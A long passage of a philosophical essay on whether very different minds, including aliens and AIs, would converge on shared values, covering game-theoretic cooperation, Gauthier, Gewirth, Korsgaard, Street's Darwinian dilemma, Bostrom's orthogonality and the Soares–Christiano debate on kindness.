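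Cooperation also does not necessarily last once a population has reached it. Suppose everyone plays tit for tat. A newcomer who cooperates unconditionally does just as well, since nobody ever defects, so such newcomers can become common by chance. Constant defectors can then invade and exploit them. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be undone by steps of this kind if agents can invent new strategies without limit. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change.) Populations therefore cycle between cooperation and defection. They argue that greater intelligence may do little to stop this, and that how agents come up with new strategies matters more. This counts against the suggestion in *Alien Axiology* that species become more cooperative as they become more intelligent.

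*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a mathematical model of populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. Each strategy is a sequence of moves, and as the sequences get longer, the proportion of starting populations that end in pure defection shrinks to zero. But the agents in this model choose from a fixed set of sequences, whereas the endless cycling arises when the set is unlimited. Together, the two results suggest that populations of flexible agents would often cooperate but might not continue to.

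### Reputation and punishment

In a large town, people often deal with strangers they'll never meet again, so threatening to end the relationship has no effect. Reputation can encourage cooperation instead. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes this mechanism, indirect reciprocity, as helping others in order to build a good name, without expecting them to return the favour.

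In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) work out when people benefit from helping others based on reputation. In each round of their model, two people meet at random. One of them, the donor, can take on a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Everyone then judges the donor good or bad, and they all agree.

In a population where nearly everyone is good and good people help only other good people, a donor who refuses to help a good person saves c but becomes bad until the next chance to help someone. Each person is as likely to be the donor as the recipient in any round they play, so a donor who refuses will on average miss one benefit, b, before they can become good again. Since b is greater than c, the donor does better by helping, even if they never see the recipient again.

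This works only if people judge one another by a suitable rule. The simplest rule, image scoring, counts any help as good and any refusal as bad. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) notes that such a simple rule can't maintain cooperation. Anyone who refuses to help a cheat loses their own good name, so people have a reason to keep helping cheats. Better rules also consider the recipient's reputation. Researchers have identified eight that sustain almost complete cooperation and that no rare newcomer can gain by breaking. Under all eight, people with good reputations help one another, anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad reputation, a good person can refuse to help a bad one without blame, and a bad person can regain a good reputation by helping a good one.

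Reputation also depends on reliable information, which is easier to get in a village than in a city. This dependence is a problem for another argument in *Alien Axiology*, that no species will dominate weaker ones, because doing so would invite a still stronger species to dominate it. The stronger species would have to know how the first had behaved and have some reason to treat it accordingly.

Punishment can also extend cooperation beyond pairs. A third party, whom the offence didn't harm, may fine the offender, attack them or drive them out. If the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating, the cheater ends up worse off. But punishing takes time and may be dangerous, so it isn't obvious why anyone does it. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, people who cooperate but never punish benefit from an orderly group and leave the effort and danger of punishing to others.

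One possible answer is that punishing becomes less of a burden once it works. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, observe that a cooperator gives up the same amount however many others cooperate, whereas a punisher gives up almost nothing when there is hardly anyone to punish. A slight advantage for groups with many punishers may then be enough to keep punishment going. It also helps to share the work, as in a later model by three of the same researchers, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, in which group members punish cheats together.

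The earliest human cooperation may have needed little of this. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, takes an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. When a band hunts together, everyone is at the kill, sees who takes too much, and has their own reason to object, so nobody has to rely on gossip or recruit outsiders to the dispute.

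### Why the theory seldom predicts which norms

The main difficulty for the view is that repeated play allows too many solutions. A group of results called the folk theorem makes this precise. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a well-known version for players who care enough about the future. Roughly, players can sustain any average payoffs possible in the game if each gets more than they could be held to if everyone else turned against them.

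Each of the two traders can be sure of at least 1 per swap by always cheating, so any arrangement that gives both an average of more than 1 can last if δ is high enough. They could both be honest every time and earn 3 each. But the salt trader could insist on cheating at every second swap while the grain trader stays honest throughout. The salt trader would then average 4 and the grain trader 1.5. If the grain trader ever refused, both would cheat from then on and the grain trader would get only 1 per swap, so the grain trader's best choice is to accept the unfair arrangement. Constant cheating by both is also an equilibrium.

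Some norms need no threats. When two people meet on a narrow path, they can pass easily if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. If a fraction p of walkers keep left, keeping left works with probability p and keeping right with probability 1 − p. Everyone does best by following the majority, so either convention will last once more than half the walkers have adopted it. Game theory predicts that regular walkers will develop a convention, but which one depends on their history.

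Norms about right and wrong can be just as arbitrary. Two of the eight reputation rules, Standing and Stern Judging, conflict when a person with a bad reputation could help someone else with a bad reputation. That person ought to help under Standing but refuse under Stern Judging, and recovers a good name by doing so. A respectable person who gives a known cheat a bed for the night keeps a good name under Standing but loses it under Stern Judging. Both rules sustain cooperation, and under either one, a newcomer who acts differently does worse than everyone else. Two species could each arrive at a stable morality and still be shocked by how the other treats its outcasts. They would agree only on more general points, such as helping those with good reputations.

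Punishment widens the range of stable outcomes further. The title of Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, gives the conclusion. Suppose a group requires everyone to wear a heavy hat. Wearing it lowers a member's payoff by 2, but the punishment for going bareheaded lowers it by 5, so everyone does best by wearing the hat. If the group also punishes those who fail to punish the bareheaded, the norm can last indefinitely even though it benefits nobody.

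*The Role of Social Reinforcement* argues that approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment, and that norms can spread this way without any inborn machinery for learning them. A child whose parents scold her for picking up a poisonous mushroom learns to avoid it without having to eat it. The argument assumes that some useful norms can arise as a by-product of simple group life, and that the group members' interests partly overlap. But newcomers might learn a useless norm, such as never going bareheaded, as easily as a useful one, because scolding teaches both in the same way.

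Some norms are more likely to emerge than others. In a game where two players prefer different meeting places but would rather meet than not, Ioannou and Romero's simulated learners most often ended up taking turns. Circumstances may also favour some norms. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* cites research in which favourable economic conditions led to more lenient judgements of reputation. Taking turns is therefore a better candidate for a widely shared norm than any particular rule about outcasts, although the folk theorem permits both.

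### Gauthier's argument

None of this gives a trader any reason to be honest with a customer who is leaving town for good and will tell nobody. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He begins with agents who care only about their own interests and asks what disposition they would choose. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever best serves its interests in each situation. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, even when it would gain more by cheating them, and doesn't cooperate with anyone else.

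If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would earn 3 with one another and 1 with anyone else. Straightforward maximisers would earn 1 with everyone, because nobody would trust them. A selfish agent would therefore do best to become a constrained maximiser. Gauthier adds that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. Many philosophers reject this step because they think an agent could have good reason to acquire a disposition that later leads it to act irrationally.

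An older objection, going back at least to Hobbes, is that the benefits come from seeming trustworthy. A straightforward maximiser that could pass for a constrained one would earn 5 from every constrained maximiser it met. Gauthier replies that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell what they are like better than chance, though not perfectly.

Whether translucency is enough depends on how well people can read one another and on how many cooperators there are. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. In all other meetings both sides defect and get 1. The average payoffs are

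constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser gains 2 from each successful partnership and loses 1 each time it is fooled, while the straightforward maximiser gains 4 from each successful deception. Being constrained therefore pays better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and are fooled 20% of the time, p/q is 4. Honesty is then the better strategy when half the population is constrained, because the ratio needs to exceed only 2.5, but not when a tenth is, because it needs to exceed 6.5. The break-even point is a fifth. Gauthier's reply therefore works where honest people are already fairly common, but it doesn't explain how they became common. Even if nearly everyone is constrained, cooperators must be more than twice as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled.

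Minds in general may not be so easy to read. Deceivers gain by becoming more convincing, and members of one species may be unable to read another's expressions. Programs that could inspect each other's code might read each other better than people do. The tournaments can't test this, because players usually aren't allowed to inspect one another.

Another objection is that a selfish agent could have as much reason to become vengeful as to become honest, since others will often give way if they can see that it will carry out its threats no matter how much doing so harms it.

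### From shared means to shared ends

Game theory strongly supports the claim that very different minds would share some means, provided they expect to meet again and can help or hurt one another. Such minds would have good reason to cooperate with those who cooperate, retaliate against cheats, protect their reputations and follow whatever conventions the others follow. The support for shared ends is much weaker. The payoffs in these models can stand for anything an agent wants, so a trader who loves her partner and one who merely wants his salt may behave identically. Gauthier's argument comes closer to establishing a shared end, since his constrained maximiser keeps agreements even when it would gain more by breaking them. But it adopted this disposition for gain, and the argument doesn't require it to care how its partners fare.

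The best evidence here for shared ends comes from the simulations by McAvoy and colleagues, who also tried a learner that wasn't selfish. It changed its strategy to reduce the difference between its payoff and its partner's and, when the two were nearly equal, to raise their total. Paired with a selfish learner, it usually brought about mutual cooperation, even if both had begun by always defecting. It accepted small losses at first and then cooperated conditionally, until cooperation became the selfish partner's best choice as well.

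The researchers then let the learning rules compete. When players changed their learning rules much more slowly than their strategies, selection favoured the rule that took account of the partner's payoff, and selfish learning became unstable in many games. When both changed at about the same pace, selection favoured selfish learning. An agent can thus earn more by aiming at something other than its own payoff, and selection can produce such aims without anyone choosing them. However, the simulations compared only two learning rules in two-player games, and "fairness" meant only equal scores.

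## The view that careful reflection brings different minds to the same values

Learning and selection give a mind its first aims, but a mind that can examine those aims may not keep them all. Many people have changed their views on slavery or the duties of wives after hearing arguments against what they grew up believing. If good arguments lead every careful thinker towards the same conclusions, minds that began with very different aims could come to endorse the same values. "Values" here means what a mind endorses on reflection, whatever its current aims.

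### The convergent morality thesis

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who appears to have written an essay about this idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the convergent morality thesis. It holds that if every possible mind worked out what it would want with more knowledge and longer thought, some non-tiny fraction of them would reach answers that roughly match one another's and ours. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it allows for any number of intelligent minds that would never agree. It is also vague, because there is no agreed way to count possible minds. The fraction could be much larger among the minds that evolution tends to produce than among all the programs that someone could write.

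Cotton-Barratt gives the thesis a probability of about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, and warns that the figure isn't robust. One reason for believing it is that people who reflect on a moral question tend to reach conclusions, and arguments for them, that would have persuaded their earlier selves. Cotton-Barratt is also more inclined to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a question for a long time than the other way round. If someone had to be given control of the universe, Cotton-Barratt would care less about that person's current moral opinions than about whether they would seriously try to find out what is right. These intuitions are stronger for morality than for taste in art but weaker than for mathematics, and they are weaker for people from distant cultures.

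All of this evidence comes from one species. One commenter on the essay replied that it shows only that humans share some assumptions and methods of argument, and added that conformity could explain part of the overlap. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that past agreement supports moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, only if people came to agree for rational reasons. People have often come to agree for other reasons. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, mention the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president reported a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values may likewise have spread because of who won certain wars, or because they suit industrial economies.

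### Paperclips and staples

Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that values paperclips above all else and another that values staples. Both would probably develop a rule against theft, because it would help them produce more of what they want. Stolen wire still ends up as paperclips or staples, but guarding wire takes time that could be spent bending it. If each workshop spent a quarter of the day on guard, ending theft would raise output by a third.

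The rule against theft belongs to the derivable part of morality because it follows from almost any end that people can further by working, given a few facts about how they live. The preference for paperclips is underivable, since nothing about theft or production could give a staple maker a reason to share it. If both societies discovered the same hill of iron ore, they could agree completely about theft and still disagree about what to make from the ore. The rule against theft is also just a means, so a society that cared only about paperclips could drop it without regret if somebody invented a lock that no thief could open.

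Cotton-Barratt suspects that much of human morality grew up in a similar way, because it helped societies to feed more people and win conflicts. But people who reflect on their morality today rarely conclude that its purpose is to make more humans. That purpose may have been scaffolding, which people eventually take down. Cotton-Barratt considers three possibilities for what would then remain:

- Each person would end up with significantly different values, and the agreement we see now would turn out to be a passing stage (40%).
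- Many people would agree with one another, but only because of human quirks that other minds lack (15%).
- People would arrive at something more universal, which some aliens would reach too, perhaps mostly those that also evolved as social creatures (45%).

Cotton-Barratt gives the lowest figure to agreement among humans alone because it needs the most complicated explanation. If reflection magnifies small differences, it should make humans' values diverge too, and if it can overcome the large differences between human cultures, it is not obvious why it should fail with every other species. Cotton-Barratt is very unsure about all three numbers. The argument from simplicity also seems to be weakened by the fact that humans have nearly the same brains, bodies and innate drives. It would not be a strange coincidence if their agreement after reflection depended on traits that all humans have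 and other minds don't. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that human kindness depends on such traits, and that an AI built differently could discard any drive resembling kindness when it reflected.

Better understanding can make the values of different minds more similar or less similar. *Science-informed normativity (2022)* gives an example of each. In the first, an egoist and a utilitarian both come to believe that some other people are partly the same person as the egoist. Little changes for the utilitarian, who already cared about everyone's pleasure, but the egoist now has a reason to care about those people. In the second, two people who both make sacrifices to avoid coercing anyone come to think of a person as a collection of parts that care about different things, such as career and relationships. Their old principle doesn't settle whether one part of a person can coerce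 another, and if they answer that question differently, they will disagree about how to live.

### Gewirth's argument from action

Some philosophers think that far more of morality is derivable than the rule against theft, because it follows from acting at all. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all agents have certain rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the steps roughly as follows:

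1. An agent chooses to act for some purpose, so she regards that purpose as worth achieving. This need not be a moral judgement, since a burglar thinks the same about burglary.
2. Whatever her purposes are, she needs freedom, meaning control over her own behaviour, and well-being, meaning life, health and the other things anyone needs to succeed at anything.
3. She must therefore regard her freedom and well-being as necessary goods, and hold that she must have them.
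4. So she must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. Her only ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so she must accept that they all have the same right.

Gewirth concludes that everyone should respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. They should also help others secure these goods when the others can't do so themselves and the helper would lose nothing comparable. Strictly, the argument shows only that every rational agent must accept this principle, but Gewirth thinks an agent could have no better reason to act on it. *Safety without alignment (2023)* points out that anyone who accepts the argument must hold that the principle also binds an artificial general intelligence. The paperclip makers would have to leave the staple makers alone,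 even though they still wouldn't value staples.

The problem is in steps 4 and 5, where "ought" can mean two things. It may mean only that the agent, looking after her own interests, demands that others leave her alone. She can then accept that every other agent makes the same demand on the same grounds, without having any reason to comply. A wrestler knows that her opponent needs to keep his balance, just as she needs to keep hers, but she doesn't conclude that she shouldn't try to throw him. Or "ought" may mean that other people have a reason to leave her alone. Step 5 would then follow, but it isn't clear how her needing something could give anyone else a reason.

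Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, collects several versions of this objection. James Sterba, for example, argued that if every agent has only a prudential right to freedom and well-being, each should look after their own and need not respect anyone else's. Bauhn replies that a prudent agent knows her purposes may change. To protect whatever she may want later, she must think of herself as an agent in general and not just as a carpenter or a book collector, and she must then recognise the same rights in every agent. The first step seems right, since someone who may give up carpentry has good reason to protect her health as well as her tools. But this gives her a reason to protect only her own health, and Bauhn grants that an interest in other people's projects could lead an agent to manipulate those people.

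Checking Gewirth's argument by computer makes it easier to see where its moral conclusion comes from. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into formal logic and used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. The conclusion follows from the premises, but they had to add some that Gewirth had left unstated. One is that if something is possible and an agent must regard it as good, then there is an obligation to bring it about. The formula leaves unspecified whose obligation it is and whose interests it is relative to. This premise is very close to what the critics deny, so a selfish mind could accept the proof as valid and still reject the premise.

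### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, Christine Korsgaard starts from people's ability to examine their own desires. She argues that an animal that wants food goes after it, whereas people can notice the desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Once they ask, they can't act until they have an answer, which requires a principle for deciding which desires to follow. Nobody else can simply impose that principle on them, because they could ask why they should obey it, so they have to adopt one as their own.

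In doing so she takes on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. A psychiatrist, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist. Her obligations come from what her identities forbid, and if she broke the obligations of the identities that matter most to her, she would no longer be who she is.

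The principle is not yet a moral one. Korsgaard says the argument so far is compatible with being an egoist, who sees herself as the steward of her own interests, or even someone who treats every passing desire as a reason. To reach morality she adds two steps. The first, which Philosophy News quotes, is that people can act only for reasons and that their humanity is the source of those reasons, so they must value their own humanity if they are to act at all. By humanity she means roughly the capacity to reflect and choose, which an alien could also have. The psychiatrist values her profession because she is a being who needs some identity to live by, so she already values being such a being, even if she has never thought about it. Korsgaard later restated the point in *Valuing Our Humanity*, saying that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value we necessarily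 place on ourselves.

The other step extends this value to everyone else. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like the words of a language, can't be private. If all reasons can be shared, a person who treats her own humanity as a source of reasons must treat other people's humanity the same way.

An egoist could accept that reasons must be public in the sense that others can understand them, but doubt that they must also give others a reason to act, as the argument requires. A staple maker can understand why her neighbours collect paperclips, and even predict what they will do next, without having any reason to collect them herself. A mind that never stepped back from its desires wouldn't face the problem at all.

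### Could a mind decline to be an agent?

Even if these arguments could be repaired, they would still derive morality from what it is to be an agent, an approach called constitutivism. David Enoch objects to any argument of this kind in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they have no authority over someone who has no reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If a philosopher told the shmagent that it wasn't really acting, it could reply that it was happy doing something similar. To persuade it, the philosopher would need to give it a reason to be an agent, which the nature of agency can't supply.

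The best reply, from Ferrero (2009) in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, is that people can put the chessboard away while they decide whether to play, but people who wonder whether to be agents are already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even someone considering suicide exercises agency in deciding. Enoch suggests that the shmagent could take part half-heartedly, like a person who moves chess pieces without caring who wins. Ferrero answers that pretending is itself a deliberate act, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

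Other defenders rely less on the claim that agency is inescapable. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question (2015)* argues that philosophers on both sides misunderstand where agency's authority comes from and so overestimate the objection.

These replies may well succeed in defending morality's authority over those who argue about it, but they do much less to show that different minds will share values. Ferrero admits that beings wholly indifferent to the standards of agency can exist, and says only that they pose no philosophical challenge, any more than a parrot that has learned to recite the shmagent's speech does. But a prediction about which values minds will have must also cover the minds that don't join the discussion. Ferrero doubts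 that indifferent beings would behave much like agents for long, which would support the prediction of shared values if it were true of every capable mind. However, he defines full agency as responding to reasons and being able to ask for and give them, and a machine might plan very well without ever asking whether its goal was worth pursuing. He also doesn't try to derive any particular moral principle from agency.

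### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Moral realists can explain convergence another way. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, different minds might discover them independently, as they might discover the same facts about prime numbers. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that what we know about evolution makes this hard to believe.

Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which helps explain why nearly everyone now thinks they have reason to care for their children. A realist must explain how this process relates to the moral truths. If there is no relation, our values could be right only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection can remove inconsistencies,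 but when we reflect we have to judge values by other values, which selection also shaped.

The realist may instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street thinks this fails as science, because caring for children would have spread by keeping children alive, whether or not it was morally right, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. By contrast, knowing where a cliff edge is does help an animal survive.

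Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing tracking theories of morality*, defends the realist by arguing that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are all flawed. A realist can also say that moral judgement is a by-product of more general abilities. Selection may have favoured our ability to reason because it helped with hunting and tool-making, and people could then have applied it to moral questions, much as they applied it to proving theorems with no survival value. This account is more promising for convergence, since any good reasoner might arrive at moral truths in the same way. But the realist has to explain how reasoning could reach those truths from starting points that selection had pushed in other directions.

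If Street is right, no shared moral truth would lead species that evolved under different pressures to the same values, and there is even less reason to expect an artificial mind to start with values like ours. Her argument doesn't rule out convergence, because similar pressures can produce similar values whether or not those values are true. Social species might all come to disapprove of cheats, for example. Moral realism wouldn't guarantee convergence either, since some minds might never look for the moral truth, or might not care about it if they found it.

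### The prospects for agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, even under reasonably good conditions, most people with power are unlikely to come to hold the correct moral view and be strongly motivated to act on it. People now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having, but these are useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, someone who cared only about pleasure might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who cared about satisfying preferences might find that life almost worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Small differences between their views could grow as they reflect further, just as two people who set off in slightly different directions end up far apart only after a long walk.

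The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing pulls them towards the same destination, but moral realism, if true, might do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that realism would make agreement more likely, but they expect the correct moral view to seem strange to most people. If moral beliefs are enough to motivate action, people may avoid learning a truth that would make them act against their own interests. If moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves, people may learn the truth without changing what they do, just as some people believe they should give more to charity but don't.

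Without moral truths, agreement would depend on the views people start with and how they choose to reflect. Two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to decide which experiences are most pleasant, and which kinds of brain or machine could produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people would answer all these questions the same way. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical mistakes, but people might choose advisers who shared their outlook, or ignore advice they disliked.

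MacAskill and Moorhouse consider much the same three possibilities as Cotton-Barratt, and they too find it implausible that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They argue that what humans have in common is not specific enough to lead everyone to exactly the same values. Such agreement would have to come from something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for one view or a goodness that anyone could recognise in certain experiences, and that would affect other minds too. They recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were possible because more is at stake if it is, but this is not evidence that convergence will happen.

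MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism about agreement conflicts less with Cotton-Barratt's 75% estimate than it seems to. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small moral disagreements could lose most of it. Cotton-Barratt's estimate requires only that some of the possible minds reach roughly the same values. Two societies that both valued knowledge and happiness but weighted them differently might converge by Cotton-Barratt's standard but not by MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

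### Bargains between minds that still disagree

The paperclip and staple makers could also agree to divide the iron ore equally. Each would get half of what it wanted without changing its mind about what was worth making, so this would be compromise rather than convergence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise is a more realistic route to a very good future than widespread moral agreement, because groups often want different things and can trade. For example, one group might be content with the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to a second group with larger ambitions.

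Cotton-Barratt suggests that many minds might reach a shared aim through acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate work out what the others would do and act as if they had made a deal. A commenter objected that minds making a deal haven't converged. Cotton-Barratt replied that the distinction may not be sharp, since agents who saw what others wanted might take those wants into account in their own reflection. This affects how to read the 75%, because only the universal outcome, at 45%, would make the thesis true by reflection alone. If the three figures cover the whole question, reaching 75% would require bargaining to bring about a shared aim in more than half of the remaining cases.

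A compromise also depends on what each side could do if they didn't reach one. Minds with the same goals have no reason to threaten each other over them, but the staple makers could threaten to melt down every paperclip unless they got more of the ore. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that even a small risk of someone carrying out such threats could cancel much of the benefit of trade.

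## The view that human values are accidents of human history

The contingency view holds that human values came from a particular history and that a different history would have produced different ones. Darwin gave an early statement of it in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), where he imagined people growing up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. Worker bees kill their brothers, and queens kill the daughters who could replace them. Darwin thought that unmarried women raised this way would consider it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering.

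Darwin thought such people would still have a conscience, because any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire one once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Social instincts are always present, whereas hunger passes and is then hard to recall, so an animal that stole food from a companion would still care about the companion after forgetting its hunger, and would regret the theft. Once the animals had language, each would also learn from public opinion what the group expected. A thinking bee would acquire a conscience in the same way, but it would feel guilty about letting a brother live. Darwin therefore expected social minds to all develop a conscience, but not to agree about right and wrong. He compared this with the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things.

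A human baby raised in a hive would still have human instincts, so the example works only if "the same conditions" include the natural selection that gave bees theirs. Darwin did explain the bees' behaviour by natural selection, since he thought their hatred of close relatives had served the community.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Their example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee a mild solution, though many societies have since given up the practice, as Sidgwick might have predicted. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe was more hostile, and rebuked Darwin for making the brutality of bees moral. She also feared that virtue would not survive if people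 believed the theory, but that would not make the theory false.

### Evolved minds and built ones

Darwin's bees at least have social instincts, but Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care even about food or injury. He adds that it would be easier to build a mind with one simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a particular island, than one with humanlike values.

People find such minds hard to imagine because the only intelligent minds they know well are human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical, and Bostrom argues that their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He also borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monster carrying off a woman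 in a torn dress. The artists apparently thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman herself and didn't consider whether a giant insect would find her attractive. People who expect any intelligent creature to find kindness appealing may be making the same mistake.

Bostrom makes an exception for a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit that person's motives. A mind's motives therefore depend on its history rather than on what it is made of. He also notes that, even if minds with almost any goal are possible, giving a machine a particular goal may not be easy in practice. A goal that is simple to describe could still be hard to instil by training.

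### Why losing one value might matter so much

*Value is Fragile*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, argues that a mind with most human values could still be disastrous if it lacked only a few. He claims that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had done either.

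Yudkowsky doesn't put this mathematically, but the idea is easier to see with a simple model. Suppose that the worth of a future depends on ten values, each of which can range from 0 to 1. If worth is their average,

W = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀)/10

then losing one value completely costs at most a tenth of the total. If worth is their product,

W = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀

then losing any one of them leaves nothing. Yudkowsky thinks that some human values, though not all, work like the factors in the product. Not everyone would agree about which ones. Someone who cares only about pleasure might think that endless repetition of the best experience was an excellent future.

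The argument also depends on boredom being peculiar to human minds. Any capable agent has a reason to explore, since it can't otherwise know which option is best. But someone who moves to a town with thirty restaurants and wants only the best dinners would try restaurants until she was fairly sure of her favourite, then eat there every night. Most people would want a change even if they knew the other restaurants were worse. Yudkowsky expects most possible minds to be like her, exploring only as much as is useful.

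Critics reply that exploration might never stop being useful. The diner has to keep trying new places if restaurants keep opening and chefs keep leaving, and minds that compete with one another would face similar constant change. This is a good reason to expect other minds to be curious as a means to their goals, at least while the world keeps changing, but it doesn't show that they would enjoy novelty for its own sake.

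Fragility affects how bad a near miss would be by human standards, not how likely other minds are to share human values. A mind with no human ancestry that learned nine of the ten values would be striking evidence of convergence, even if it created a worthless future.

### Other ways to do the work of kindness

The two sides have argued most about kindness. Defenders of convergence suggest that a young mind rewarded for getting on with others might come to value kindness for its own sake, much as people do. They point out that people who care about nobody have not taken over the human population. Others can often detect such people, who do worse as a result.

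In 2022 Soares replied that niceness is unnatural, and gave four reasons. He claimed that kindness is only one of several ways to do what it did for our ancestors, and that the human version is full of specific detail. He also claimed that empathy depends on quirks of the human brain, and that a mind that reflects on its kindness may get rid of it.

Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making it easier to form alliances. Soares points out that an agent could also win allies by having a record of honesty, by letting others see how it thinks, or by merging with them into a single agent. People can't merge or open their minds for inspection, but programs might be able to do both, so software could quite plausibly gain trust without kindness. The point is weaker for animals. Our ancestors could also build reputations for honesty, yet they became kind anyway, so knowing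 that an alternative exists isn't enough to tell how often evolution or learning will produce it.

A reviewer of most of the shard theory posts agreed with Soares that kindness won't appear by default, and that trying to repeat the evolutionary pressures behind it would almost certainly fail. But the reviewer thought researchers could instead work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar, just as someone can copy a clock without repeating the history of clockmaking. If so, minds unlike ours could be kind, but only if someone designed them to be.

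### How much of the detail matters

Soares argues that even if a mind solves the problem of trust by adopting some of its partners' aims, it could do so in many ways. The mind might adopt all of a partner's aims or only a few. It might forgive one betrayal or twenty, notice some kinds of cheating and overlook others, and merely tolerate its neighbours or seek their company. Power corrupts some people, and a different kind of power might corrupt an alien, whose partners wouldn't know to watch for it.

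This makes it very unlikely that another mind would have exactly the human form of kindness. But people differ in how long they stay patient and how many strangers they help, and we call many of them kind. The shard theory reviewer wasn't much concerned with reproducing everyday human niceness, and thought the hard part was getting a mind to care about others for their own sake at all.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned the argument from detail in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a later post by Soares. Yudkowsky had listed about ten facts that helped make humans kind. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, and lived close to their allies. Christiano objected that each of these facts seems to contribute independently, and that there is no evidence humans were unusually lucky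 to have them. Other species would presumably have different circumstances that encouraged kindness.

The disagreement depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, each with an even chance of being present in any given species. If kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will be kind. If any three are enough, about 95% will be. The real causes are surely less tidy, but a long list of them makes kindness rare only if most of them are necessary, and listing them doesn't show that.

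Christiano also argued that humans, the only example we have, are at least slightly kind to creatures too weak to reward or punish them. He thinks people would give well over a millionth of their resources to help such creatures get what they want, so it would be odd to feel sure that other minds would care a million times less. One objection is that any species will think its own peculiarities are common. Christiano answered that this would be a fair criticism if people had predicted that their AI would like art, because people ask about art only because they like it. But even an unkind species would want to know whether a more powerful mind was going to kill it.

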